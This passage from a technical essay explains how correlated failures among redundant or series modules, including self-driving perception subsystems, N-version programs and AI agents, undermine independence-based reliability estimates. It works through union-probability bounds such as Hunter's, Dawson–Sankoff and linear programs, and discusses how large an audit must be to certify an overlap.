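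Agrawal and colleagues treat a more general problem, in which a cost depends on which of several random events occur. Their correlation gap is the largest expected cost that any dependence can produce, divided by the expected cost under independence. (According to *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016), they named the ratio, but others had proved the main inequality in 2007.) The gap is at most $e/(e-1)$ if the cost never falls when another event occurs and is submodular, meaning that an event adds no more to the cost when other events have occurred than when they haven't. Series failure meets both conditions, because the first module failure brings the system down and later ones add nothing.

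A redundant system has the opposite structure, because the whole loss occurs only when the last channel fails. Loss functions whose increments grow in this way are supermodular, and Agrawal and colleagues show that their correlation gap can grow exponentially with the number of events.

In their example, a planner buys network capacity for ten sites that each request one unit with probability one half. Nine units cost 9 in advance and ten cost 12, but a missing unit costs 1,024 later. Under independence, the probability that all ten sites request a unit is 1/1,024, so buying nine units has an expected cost of 10 and looks like the better plan. If the sites always make their requests together, buying nine units has an expected cost of 521.

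For two redundant channels, independence gives a joint failure probability of $p_1p_2$, but the true value can be as high as $\min(p_1, p_2)$, which is $1/\max(p_1, p_2)$ times as large. At 2% per channel, independence gives 0.0004, while the true value may be 0.02, a factor of 50. The factor is 1,000 for two channels at 0.1% and 2,500 for three channels at 2%. The product can therefore understate the joint probability by a larger factor when the channels are more reliable or there are more of them. Mobileye's figure for missing a critical object is such a product, so relying on it requires separate evidence about how often the company's two subsystems miss the same object.

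### Systems that mix series and redundant parts

In the vehicle with duplicated perception, positive dependence can raise or lower the failure probability. If all four modules fail independently, the vehicle fails on 1.53% of missions. If planning and control failures are nested and everything else is independent, the failure rate falls to 1.04%. If the two perception channels always fail together and everything else is independent, it rises to 3.47%.

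Esary and colleagues give a bound for such systems based on minimal cuts. A minimal cut is a set of modules that brings the system down if all of them fail, and that would no longer do so with any one left out. The vehicle's cuts are the pair of perception channels, planning alone and control alone. If the module failures are associated, so are the cut failures, and

$$P(\text{system fails}) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_j \big(1 - P(\text{every module in cut } j \text{ fails})\big).$$

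Multiplying across cuts is therefore conservative, but multiplying inside a cut is not, so the joint failure probability of the two channels has to be estimated without multiplying. If the channels fail together on 60 missions in 10,000, the bound for the vehicle is 2.09%.

Majority voting has the same weakness as redundancy. The car described earlier, which brakes when two of its three sensors agree, would fail to brake on 0.12% of missions if the sensors failed independently. With nested failures it would fail on 2%, seventeen times as often. The error is much smaller when the voters are unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three AI agents that each fail 39% of the time and need a majority to succeed. The vote would fail 34% of the time if the agents failed independently, and about 37% of the time under a joint distribution that matches the correlation they measured.

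## How strongly module failures depend on each other in practice

Separately built modules tend to fail together more often than independence predicts. In experiments that counted joint failures, the results range from no measurable excess to about a thousand times the predicted rate for the worst pairs. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software and language models, and little of it from self-driving car sensors.

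The studies use different measures of dependence. The overlap ratio divides the number of missions on which both modules fail by the number on which at least one does. The odds ratio multiplies the number on which both fail by the number on which neither does, then divides by the product of the two counts on which exactly one fails. It equals 1 under independence. For two perception channels that each fail on 200 of 10,000 missions, the measures compare like this:

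| Both fail on | Multiple of independence | Second fails if first fails | Overlap ratio | Correlation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 10% | 5% | 0.08 | 6 |
| 60 | 15 | 30% | 18% | 0.29 | 30 |
| 180 | 45 | 90% | 82% | 0.90 | 4,400 |

### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions in parallel and uses the majority's output. Its promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other,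 and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed.

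The tenfold excess understates the dependence, because a test counts once however many programs fail on it. The average pair of programs failed together on 13 tests, 36 times the 0.36 that independence predicts. Pairs also varied widely. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of them, although independence predicts only 0.3 shared failures. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, but never on the same test as any Virginia program.

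About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and a second program to fail 37 times, always on tests where the first also failed. Knight and Leveson suggest that such shared misconceptions may be harder to remove by debugging than slips that only one programmer makes.

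The experiment covered a single problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. The authors concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Forty-eight programs, from five agent systems and in three programming languages, passed the acceptance tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

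Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The average group failed on 131 inputs, about a third of the 387 for the average single program, so voting helped. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed on about 0.3 inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs were supposed to use the smallest circle that contains three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three.

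A broader test had similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independence would have given, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases (such as inputs of the maximum size), where a backup is most useful.

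The best pair of models solved 97% of its problems by voting, but the stronger of the two solved 98% alone. Many of the twelve models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages may not hold for current models.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offered an explanation that doesn't require the programmers to influence each other. Treat each version as a random draw from all the programs that someone might write to the specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that such a program fails on input $x$, which measures how difficult the input is. Two versions drawn independently both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the joint failure probability is

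$$E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p = E[\theta]$ is the average failure probability of one version. The joint probability equals the independence figure $p^2$ only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose one mission in 15 is hard, and two perception channels each fail on 30% of hard missions and never on the others. Suppose also that neither channel affects the other, and that their failures are independent within the hard missions. Each channel then fails on 2% of all missions. Both fail on 60 missions in 10,000, compared with 4 if their failures were independent across all missions.

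Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, so that different inputs can be hard for each. With difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the joint probability becomes

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = p_Ap_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance can be negative, as in the earlier example of a camera that is worse at night and a lidar that is worse by day. Even when it is positive, mixing methods helps in one sense. Because $(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2$ is never negative,

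$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] \le \tfrac12\big(E[\theta_A^2] + E[\theta_B^2]\big).$$

So a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs if one method is much better than the other.

Both formulas describe the average pair of versions. A particular pair can be much worse, like the two programs from Virginia and Irvine that shared 323 failures, so anyone who relies on two particular modules needs data on those two. The data can also go out of date, because debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

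### The beta factor

Hardware engineers have a simpler model for common-cause failures, which appears in IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The beta factor $\beta$ is the share of a channel's failures whose cause disables the other channel as well. The remaining failures are independent. For two identical channels,

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

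With $p = 0.02$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the channels fail together on about 23 missions in 10,000, nearly six times as often as if they were independent. If each channel fails only once in 10,000 missions, the same $\beta$ gives a joint probability of $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the $10^{-8}$ expected under independence. Once the common-cause term dominates, halving each channel's failure rate only halves the joint rate, whereas it would cut the joint rate to a quarter if the channels were independent.

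Engineers usually get $\beta$ from a checklist rather than from failure data. They score the design on factors such as physical separation and diversity of components, then use the standard's table to convert the score into a value, which is between 1% and 10% for sensors. This method is for hardware failures, and there is no good reason to expect its values to fit neural networks or other software. In Knight and Leveson's data, when one program failed, another chosen at random also failed 1.8% of the time, which is within that range, but in their worst pair, one program failed every time the other did.

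### Two agents on the same mission

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied how much two AI agents had in common. In each mission, one agent handled a retail or financial task and passed its output to a second agent. Fixed code, not another model, decided whether each agent had kept its contract. The first agent always ran the same language model. The second ran that model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, for 6,000 missions each:

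| Second agent | Both fail | Only first fails | Only second fails | Neither fails | Overlap ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 2,177 | 189 | 52 | 3,582 | 90% | 784 |
| Same vendor, different model | 2,289 | 66 | 757 | 2,888 | 74% | 131 |
| Different vendor | 1,987 | 289 | 225 | 3,499 | 79% | 107 |

When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. There were 2.5 times as many joint failures as the roughly 879 expected under independence. With failure rates near 40%, this ratio could hardly have been higher, because joint failures could not exceed the 2,229 missions on which the second agent failed.

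Changing vendor raises the overlap ratio from 74% to 79%, which makes the two agents' failures look more dependent. The ratio rises because the same-vendor model was weaker and failed alone on 757 missions. Those missions enlarge the denominator but don't show whether the two agents tend to fail together. If one module fails on 10% of missions and another on 20%, the overlap ratio can't exceed 50%, even if the second always fails when the first does.

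The odds ratio doesn't have this ceiling. Doubling both counts in which the second agent fails leaves it unchanged, because one count is in the numerator and the other in the denominator. By this measure, using a different model lowered the association substantially, but the difference between the two vendor conditions was within sampling error. Bhardwaj and colleagues tried two other arrangements of agents and again found that using a different model lowered the association, but using a different vendor didn't consistently lower it further.

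The overlap ratio and the odds ratio can diverge widely, as they did in a follow-up run with Grok 4.5 as the first agent. Grok failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, and the second agent failed on all 33. The second agent also failed on 80 others, so the overlap ratio was 29%. To work out how often a redundant pair fails, a designer still needs the count of joint failures, which the odds ratio gives only in combination with the two marginals.

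Errors passed downstream in the handoff may explain some of the dependence in the main experiment. To check, Bhardwaj and colleagues ran agents that worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. Their failures were still strongly associated. In a group of three such agents, the odds ratio between the failures of two running the same model was about 142, compared with 784 in the handoff, which is consistent with the handoff adding some dependence.

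The vendor result is based on one replacement model per condition. These models also differed in ability, so it is hard to separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of using a better or worse one. The paper leads with the odds ratio, a choice made after seeing the data, but it also reports the preregistered measure, which also shows less dependence when the model changes.

Models from different vendors can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random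 guessing among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both models fail together. They matter for voting because two models that give the same wrong answer can outvote a correct one, and comparing their two answers would not reveal the error. Some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader, so even models that err independently would agree more often than random guessing predicts. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even across companies, so using better models may not make the errors more diverse.

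*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared flaws than they seem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models face the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in their reasoning.

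### Shared models or shared difficulty

A strong correlation between two modules could come from something they have in common internally, or from inputs that are hard for any module. Li tried to separate these explanations using the earlier security pipeline, which classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Six language models performed both steps on the same traffic, and Li compared three ways of pairing their results:

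| Traffic data | Same model for both steps | Different models | Same model, samples shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-connected devices | 0.513 | 0.509 | 0.006 |
| Denial-of-service attacks | 0.013 | 0.028 | −0.004 |

The figures are correlations between the failures of the two steps. In the first dataset, using different models hardly changed the correlation. Pairing each first-step result with the second-step result for a random other sample removed it. Li concludes that the dependence came from samples that were hard for every model, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would suggest. There was almost no correlation in the second dataset.

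The test could have missed a moderate effect of sharing a model. In the first dataset, the 95% confidence interval for the extra covariance from using the same model runs from −0.0057 to 0.0053, and the total covariance is 0.018. Sharing a model could therefore account for up to about 30% of the total.

Bhardwaj and colleagues did find a clear effect of sharing a model, possibly because their agents ran the same unmodified model on one mission. Li's two steps performed different tasks, and Li had fine-tuned the model separately for each. Sharing a model may matter most when two modules do the same job, as in a redundant pair.

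In the first version of the experiment, Li had found a much higher average correlation, 0.78, and attributed it to the shared model. It actually came from the labels, because in all 20,958 samples that Li checked, the second step's correct answer was just another name for the first step's category. The two steps were in effect the same task. When Li gave the second step a different task, the average correlation fell to 0.30.

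The same thing can happen whenever one label determines another. Suppose one module decides whether an object is a vehicle and another classifies it as a car, a truck or a bus. If the system forces the two answers to be consistent, every error about "vehicle" is also an error about the type. With failure rates of 2% for the first module and 3% for the second, the correlation is 0.81 regardless of what the networks have learned. The joint failures are real, but training a different network for the second module would not remove them, so it makes sense to check how the contracts define failure before looking for a cause inside the models.

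### Camera, radar and lidar

Mobileye's practice of multiplying the failure probabilities of its two perception subsystems goes back to *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua. They required the subsystems to be only approximately independent, meaning that the probability that both fail is at most $c$ times the product of their separate failure probabilities, for some modest constant $c$. In the earlier example of two channels that fail together on 60 missions in 10,000, $c$ would have to be at least 15.

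The attraction is again that less test data is needed. They argued that, for a target of one safety-critical perception error in $10^9$, testing each subsystem on about $10^5$ examples could replace testing the whole system on about $10^9$. Cameras, radar and lidar rely on different physics, which makes a low $c$ plausible except in scenes that are hard for several of them at once.

But $c$ is itself a claim about joint failures. To show from data alone that two subsystems rarely fail together, someone has to run both on about $10^9/c$ examples. Butler and Finelli had already made the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at extremely low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take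 it for granted.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic replied to the redundancy argument. They trained neural networks to recognise digits and found correlated errors even when the networks had separate training data and different architectures. Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more than those measures did, but not enough to achieve the full saving in test data that independent errors would allow.

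The experiment shows that separate training doesn't guarantee independence, but it can't be used to estimate $c$ for a car. Recognizing digits is very different from perceiving traffic, and several views of one shape differ less than a camera image differs from a radar return. A car that runs two perception subsystems side by side could log the obstacles that both miss, if another source established which obstacles were really there. Public counts of this kind are hard to find, so outsiders have little basis for judging how small $c$ is.

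## Tighter bounds from pairs of modules that fail together

Counting how often pairs of modules fail together can narrow the range for a series system a great deal. Suppose the makers of the three-module vehicle run all the modules on the same missions and find these overlaps:

| Pair | Overlap | Joint failures per 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and planning | 0.006 | 60 |
| Perception and control | 0.002 | 20 |
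| Planning and control | 0.001 | 10 |

The vehicle then fails on between 2.6% and 2.7% of missions, compared with a range of 2% to 3.5% from the marginals alone. We treat the overlaps as exact until the end of the section, which covers what it takes to measure them.

### Subtracting the overlaps

The 350 module failures in 10,000 missions count a mission twice if two modules fail on it. Subtracting the 90 joint failures removes the extra count. But if all three modules fail on a mission, the sum counts it three times and the subtraction removes it three times, once for each pair, so it has to be added back. The result is the inclusion-exclusion formula:

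$$P(F_1 \cup F_2 \cup F_3) = S_1 - S_2 + S_3.$$

Here $S_1$ is the sum of the marginals, $S_2$ is the sum of the overlaps and $S_3$ is the probability that all three modules fail. With $m$ modules, the signs keep alternating up to $S_m$, where $S_r$ is the sum of the joint failure probabilities of all groups of $r$ modules.

By Bonferroni's inequalities, stopping the sum early gives an upper bound if the last term was added and a lower bound if it was subtracted. So $S_1$ is Boole's upper bound, and $S_1 - S_2$ is a lower bound, which is 0.026 for the vehicle.

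For two modules, $S_1 - S_2$ is exactly the failure probability. For three or more it is only a lower bound, so an engineer who used it as an upper bound corrected for dependence would understate the risk. A mission with $N$ module failures contributes $N - N(N-1)/2$ to $S_1 - S_2$, which is 1 for one or two failures, but 0 for three and −2 for four.

Li points out that if three modules always fail on the same missions, $S_1 - S_2$ is zero however often they fail. Li also extrapolated from the security pipeline's average correlation of 0.298, splitting a total failure budget of 10% equally among the stages. $S_1 - S_2$ is then 0.068 for three stages and reaches zero at eight, even though each of the eight still fails 1.25% of the time.

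### Hunter's bound

An upper bound can subtract some of the overlaps but not all. We can see which by adding the modules one at a time and counting only the newly failed missions. Perception fails on 200. Planning adds the missions on which it fails and perception works, which is 100 − 60 = 40. Control adds the missions on which it fails and the other two both work. The overlaps don't determine that number, but it is at most the number on which control fails and perception works, 50 − 20 = 30. At most 270 missions fail in total, so the failure probability is at most 0.027.

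This calculation compared each new module with one earlier module. Draw the modules as nodes, and draw an edge for each comparison, weighted by the overlap of the two modules. The edges form a spanning tree, which means that they connect all the nodes without making a loop. Any spanning tree $T$ gives a valid upper bound:

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \;-\! \sum_{(i,j)\in T} P(F_i \cap F_j).$$

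The proof again counts how many times each mission is included. If $N$ modules fail on a mission, the sum of the marginals counts that mission $N$ times. Without a loop, $N$ nodes have at most $N-1$ edges among them, so the subtraction removes at most $N-1$ counts and leaves at least one. Subtracting every overlap fails because three nodes can then have three edges, which form a loop and remove all three counts.

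David Hunter's 1976 bound uses the tree with the largest total overlap. The vehicle has three trees:

| Module in the middle | Joint failures subtracted | Upper bound on failed missions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60 + 20 | 270 |
| Planning | 60 + 10 | 280 |
| Control | 20 + 10 | 320 |

With $m$ modules there are $m^{m-2}$ trees, which is 100 million for ten modules. Platz (1982), in *Bounds for the probability of a union*, gives a procedure that builds a tree in $m-1$ steps without listing them all. It starts with any module and repeatedly adds the remaining module that has the largest overlap with one already in the tree. It is a standard result that this greedy choice finds the best spanning tree, although Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability Using Partial Information*, call a tree found by a similar greedy algorithm sub-optimal.

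Each mission's remaining count is the number of separate clusters that the failed modules form in the tree, so the bound is exact if they always form a single cluster. For the vehicle, the bound is exact if planning and control never fail together while perception works. That is plausible if most joint failures start with a perception error, but less so if some road conditions are hard for planning and control but not for perception.

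For three modules, Li proves that no upper bound based only on marginals and overlaps can improve on Hunter's. For four or more, a better bound sometimes exists. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with four events in which Hunter's bound is 0.800 and the highest probability consistent with the marginals and overlaps is 0.784. They also cite a result by Boros and colleagues that Hunter's bound is the tightest possible for any number of modules when each overlap is known only to be at least some value. Test data often support only such a minimum, in the form of a lower confidence limit on the overlap.

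### Bounds from structural engineering

Structural engineers have the same problem. A bridge or offshore platform is a series system of failure modes, such as a beam bending too far or a column buckling. A heavy load makes many of these modes more likely at once.

Several bounds in use are special cases of the tree bound. Kounias's 1968 upper bound pairs one chosen event with each of the others, so its tree is a star. The bound that Vanmarcke and Ditlevsen derived in the 1970s takes the events in a fixed order and pairs each with the earlier event it overlaps most. Both restrict the choice of tree, so neither can be lower than Hunter's bound.

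Ditlevsen's bounds include a lower limit too. When event $i$ joins the count, it adds at least its own probability minus its overlaps with all the earlier events, and it never adds less than zero:

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\ge\; p_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \max\Big(0,\; p_i - \sum_{j<i} P(F_i \cap F_j)\Big).$$

For the vehicle, this gives 0.020 + 0.004 + 0.002 = 0.026. The result can depend on the order of the events, so several orders are worth trying.

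These bounds tend to spread apart when many failure modes are strongly correlated. Ditlevsen (1982) showed that conditioning can keep them close even if most or all of the correlations are high. The same idea works for modules. If darkness causes many of the joint failures, an engineer can calculate separate bounds for night and day missions, then average them, weighting each by its share of missions. The averaged Hunter bound is never higher than the pooled bound, because night and day can each use their own best tree. However, the engineer must estimate the overlaps separately for each condition, using fewer missions for each estimate.

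### Better lower bounds

$S_1 - S_2$ is a poor lower bound when many modules fail at once, and it can even be negative. Dawson and Sankoff found a better one in 1967 that uses the same two sums. For any whole number $k$, the product $(N-k)(N-k-1)$ is never negative, because it multiplies two consecutive whole numbers. For $k \ge 1$, rearranging this gives

$$1 \;\ge\; \frac{2N}{k+1} - \frac{N(N-1)}{k(k+1)}.$$

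The right-hand side is zero on missions with no failures, so its average over all missions can't exceed the system's failure probability. The average of $N$ is $S_1$ and the average of $N(N-1)/2$ is $S_2$, so

$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\ge\; \frac{2S_1}{k+1} - \frac{2S_2}{k(k+1)}, \qquad k = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2S_2}{S_1} \right\rfloor.$$

The brackets round down. Any $k$ of at least 1 gives a valid lower bound, and this choice gives the highest. The ratio $2S_2/S_1$ is the average number of other modules that fail alongside a failed module. For the vehicle, the ratio is about 0.51, so $k = 1$ and the bound is again $S_1 - S_2 = 0.026$. For three modules that always fail together, the ratio is 2, so $k = 3$ and the bound equals the true failure probability, while $S_1 - S_2$ is zero.

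Yang and colleagues prove that no better lower bound exists if only $S_1$ and $S_2$ are known. They construct events that attain this bound, with every failure involving either $k$ or $k+1$ of the events.

An engineer who has measured the overlaps usually knows more than the two sums. Kuai, Alajaji and Takahara (2000), in *A lower bound on the probability of a finite union of events*, use each module's marginal $p_i$ and its total overlap with the others, $\beta_i$. If $N$ modules fail on a mission, each one gets a share of $1/N$, so that every failed mission counts once. The average share of each module has a lower limit like Dawson and Sankoff's, and adding these limits gives

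$$P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_m) \;\ge\; \sum_i \left( \frac{2p_i}{k_i+1} - \frac{\beta_i}{k_i(k_i+1)} \right), \qquad k_i = 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{\beta_i}{p_i} \right\rfloor.$$

Kuai and colleagues prove that this bound is never worse than Dawson and Sankoff's. In one of their examples, with six events and a true probability of 0.789, it gives 0.725 and Dawson and Sankoff's gives 0.701. For the vehicle, every $k_i$ is 1, and the bound is again 0.026.

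Kounias's lower bound applies $S_1 - S_2$ to whichever subset of the modules gives the highest value. This is valid because a series system fails whenever any module in the subset fails. Leaving out modules that mostly fail alongside others can raise the bound a lot.

### Larger systems

With three modules that rarely fail together, these methods agree. They differ in a harder case from Platz, with ten events whose probabilities add up to 1.41. Platz calculated most of the figures below, and the formulas above give the rest:

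| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet (marginals only) | 0.300 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, $S_1 - S_2$ | 0.068 | |
| Dawson–Sankoff | 0.493 | |
| Kuai–Alajaji–Takahara | 0.514 | |
| Ditlevsen, in the order listed | 0.539 | 0.969 |
| Kounias | 0.578 | 0.948 |
| Hunter | | 0.918 |

Even with all 45 overlaps, the best range is 0.578 to 0.918. *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, by Yang, Alajaji and Takahara, reports worse cases. In one, a randomly generated system of 17 events had a true union probability of 0.168, but Hunter's bound was 0.73. A bound that also used joint probabilities for groups of three was 0.22. However, whenever any event occurred in that system, more than eight occurred on average. Reliable modules should be much closer to the three-module vehicle, where most failed missions involve a single failure.

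$S_1 - S_2$ is also less reliable when there are many overlaps to estimate. Twenty modules have 190 pairs, and small errors in 190 estimates can add up to more than the probability being bounded. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bonferroni inequalities* mentions this as a reason such sums can be impractical. Hunter's bound subtracts only 19 overlaps for the same twenty modules.

The methods also work for fault trees, with minimal cuts in place of modules. Platz took a tree with ten minimal cuts that share components, and independent basic failures, each with probability 0.1. The exact probability of system failure was 0.0580. Boole's bound was 0.0631, the bound from association was 0.0614 and Hunter's was 0.0605.

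A redundant pair fails only when both modules fail, so the probability that they fail together is the system's failure probability. With three redundant channels, the probability that two fail together gives only an upper bound, because all three can't fail together more often than any two of them do. For a vote that needs two of three sensors, the pair probabilities give both a lower and an upper bound. When each pair of sensors misses an obstacle together on 20 of 10,000 missions, the vote fails on 20 missions if these are the same missions for all three pairs, and on 60 if no two pairs share a mission.

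### If every pair is independent

Overlaps tighten the union bound most when modules often fail together. Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out how much tighter it becomes if every pair of modules is independent instead. Each overlap is then the product of two marginals, and the best tree connects every module to the one that fails most often. Write $p$ for the largest marginal and $a$ for the sum of the others. If $a \le 1$, the upper bound is

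$$a + p - ap.$$

They prove that some pairwise independent distribution reaches this bound, so pairwise independence alone can't justify a lower one. Boole's bound is at most 4/3 times as high, hence the saving of up to a quarter mentioned earlier. The ratio reaches 4/3 when $a = p = 1/2$, where Boole's bound is 1 and this one is 3/4.

For reliable modules, pairwise independence barely tightens the bound. It lowers the vehicle's bound from 0.035 to 0.0347, which hardly justifies the testing needed to show that every pair is independent. The measured probabilities of two modules failing together are far higher than independence would imply, and using them lowers the bound from 0.035 to 0.027.

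### What it costs to measure an overlap

Measuring an overlap requires running both modules on the same missions and checking each module's output against the truth. Li calls this an audit and asks how large it has to be. Suppose two modules fail together with probability $q$. An audit of $n$ missions finds no joint failure with probability $(1-q)^n$, and in that case it can't rule out an overlap of zero. If the auditors accept a chance $\beta$ of this outcome, they need

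$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log \beta}{\log(1-q)} \;\approx\; \frac{\log(1/\beta)}{q}$$

missions, using natural logarithms. With $\beta$ = 5%, that is about 500 missions for perception and planning, 1,500 for perception and control, and 3,000 for planning and control. Li also proves that no other valid method needs much less data. If the method may wrongly report a positive overlap 5% of the time, it still needs about $2.3/q$ missions, compared with $3/q$ here.

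Passing this threshold shows only that some overlap exists. If 500 missions include one joint failure, the 95% lower confidence limit on the overlap is about 0.0001, which is a sixtieth of the true value of 0.006.

Li's certificate replaces the probabilities in Hunter's bound with confidence limits. It adds the upper limits for each module's failure probability, then subtracts the lower limits for the probabilities that paired modules fail together, using the pairs in the best tree. The auditors may choose the tree after seeing the data because the limits hold for all pairs at once. They could also ignore the modules and calculate one upper limit from the number of missions on which the system failed.

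Suppose an audit of 10,000 missions finds the expected numbers of module failures and joint failures, and that all three modules fail together on 5 missions. The vehicle then fails on 265. Allowing a 5% chance of error in total, divided equally among the limits that each method uses, the results are roughly:

| Method | Upper limit on system failure |
|---|---|
| Marginals only | 4.2% |
| Marginals and overlaps (Li's certificate) | 3.8% |
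| Failed missions counted directly | 2.9% |

The overlaps lower the certificate, but it is still above the 3.5% that Boole's bound gives when the marginals are known exactly. This is because each marginal has its own margin of error, and the certificate adds them all.

Li found the same pattern in the intrusion-detection pipeline. Each of its two steps was guaranteed to fail at most 5% of the time, so Boole's bound was 10% before any audit. Averaged over 12 combinations of language model and dataset, the direct count gave an upper limit of 8.6%, which is 13.7% lower than Boole's bound. The modular certificate's limit was only 0.6% lower. Without the overlap, the audited marginals gave 10.6%, which is worse than the 10% bound available without an audit.

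These audits used 3,500 samples for one dataset and 1,376 for the other. With 397 and 109 samples, even the direct count gave a bound of 12.4%. With the larger audits, the direct count gave a bound below 10% for all six models on traffic from internet-connected devices, but for only one of the six on denial-of-service attacks. The observed failure rates on those attacks ran from 8.7% to 10.6%, which left little or no gap below 10%. The number of samples needed to show that a risk is below a target grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so halving the gap takes about four times as much data.

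The 10% guarantee holds on average over the random data used to calibrate the two steps, so a particular pipeline can be worse. The audited limits apply to the specific pipelines that Li tested, which is usually what a safety case needs.

Counting failures directly is therefore better when someone can audit the whole system. The modular certificate is for cases where nobody can, such as when suppliers share pass-or-fail records for pairs of modules but no one has run all the modules together. It could also save work when the makers replace the control module, because their figure for perception and planning should still hold, provided the new controller doesn't change the situations the car gets into. Li tested the certificate only on two steps, where there is one overlap and no tree to choose, so its performance on longer pipelines is not yet known.

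## Linear programs over every possible joint distribution

A linear program gives the tightest possible range for the system failure probability by finding its lowest and highest values across all joint distributions that fit the measurements. With four or more modules, Hunter's bound and the other formulas based on overlaps can give a wider range.

George Boole asked what can be worked out about the probability of a union from the probabilities of only some of the intersections. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace the modern treatment to Theodore Hailperin, who wrote Boole's problem as a linear program in 1965. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints.

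### The program for three modules

The unknowns are the probabilities of the $2^m$ patterns of success and failure. Write $x_T$ for the probability that the modules in the set $T$ fail and all the others work. Each measurement is a sum of some of these unknowns. For example, perception's marginal is the sum over all patterns in which perception fails. If $b_S$ is the measured probability that all the modules in $S$ fail, the program for a series system is

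$$\text{minimise or maximise}\;\; \sum_{T \neq \emptyset} x_T \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{T} x_T = 1, \quad \sum_{T \supseteq S} x_T = b_S, \quad x_T \ge 0,$$

with one middle constraint for each measured $S$.

The three-module vehicle has eight unknowns. The three marginals, the three overlaps and the requirement that everything sums to 1 supply seven equations, so one number remains free. Let $t$ be the number of missions in 10,000 on which all three modules fail. With overlaps of 60, 20 and 10 missions, the rest follows by subtraction:

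| Modules that fail | Missions per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| All three | $t$ |
| Perception and planning only | $60 - t$ |
| Perception and control only | $20 - t$ |
| Planning and control only | $10 - t$ |
| Perception only | $120 + t$ |
| Planning only | $30 + t$ |
| Control only | $20 + t$ |
| None | $9{,}740 - t$ |

No entry can be negative, so $t$ lies between 0 and 10. The vehicle fails on $260 + t$ missions, so the identified interval for its failure probability is 0.026 to 0.027. The table is a valid joint distribution at $t = 0$ and at $t = 10$, so both ends are attained, and mixtures of the two distributions give every value in between.

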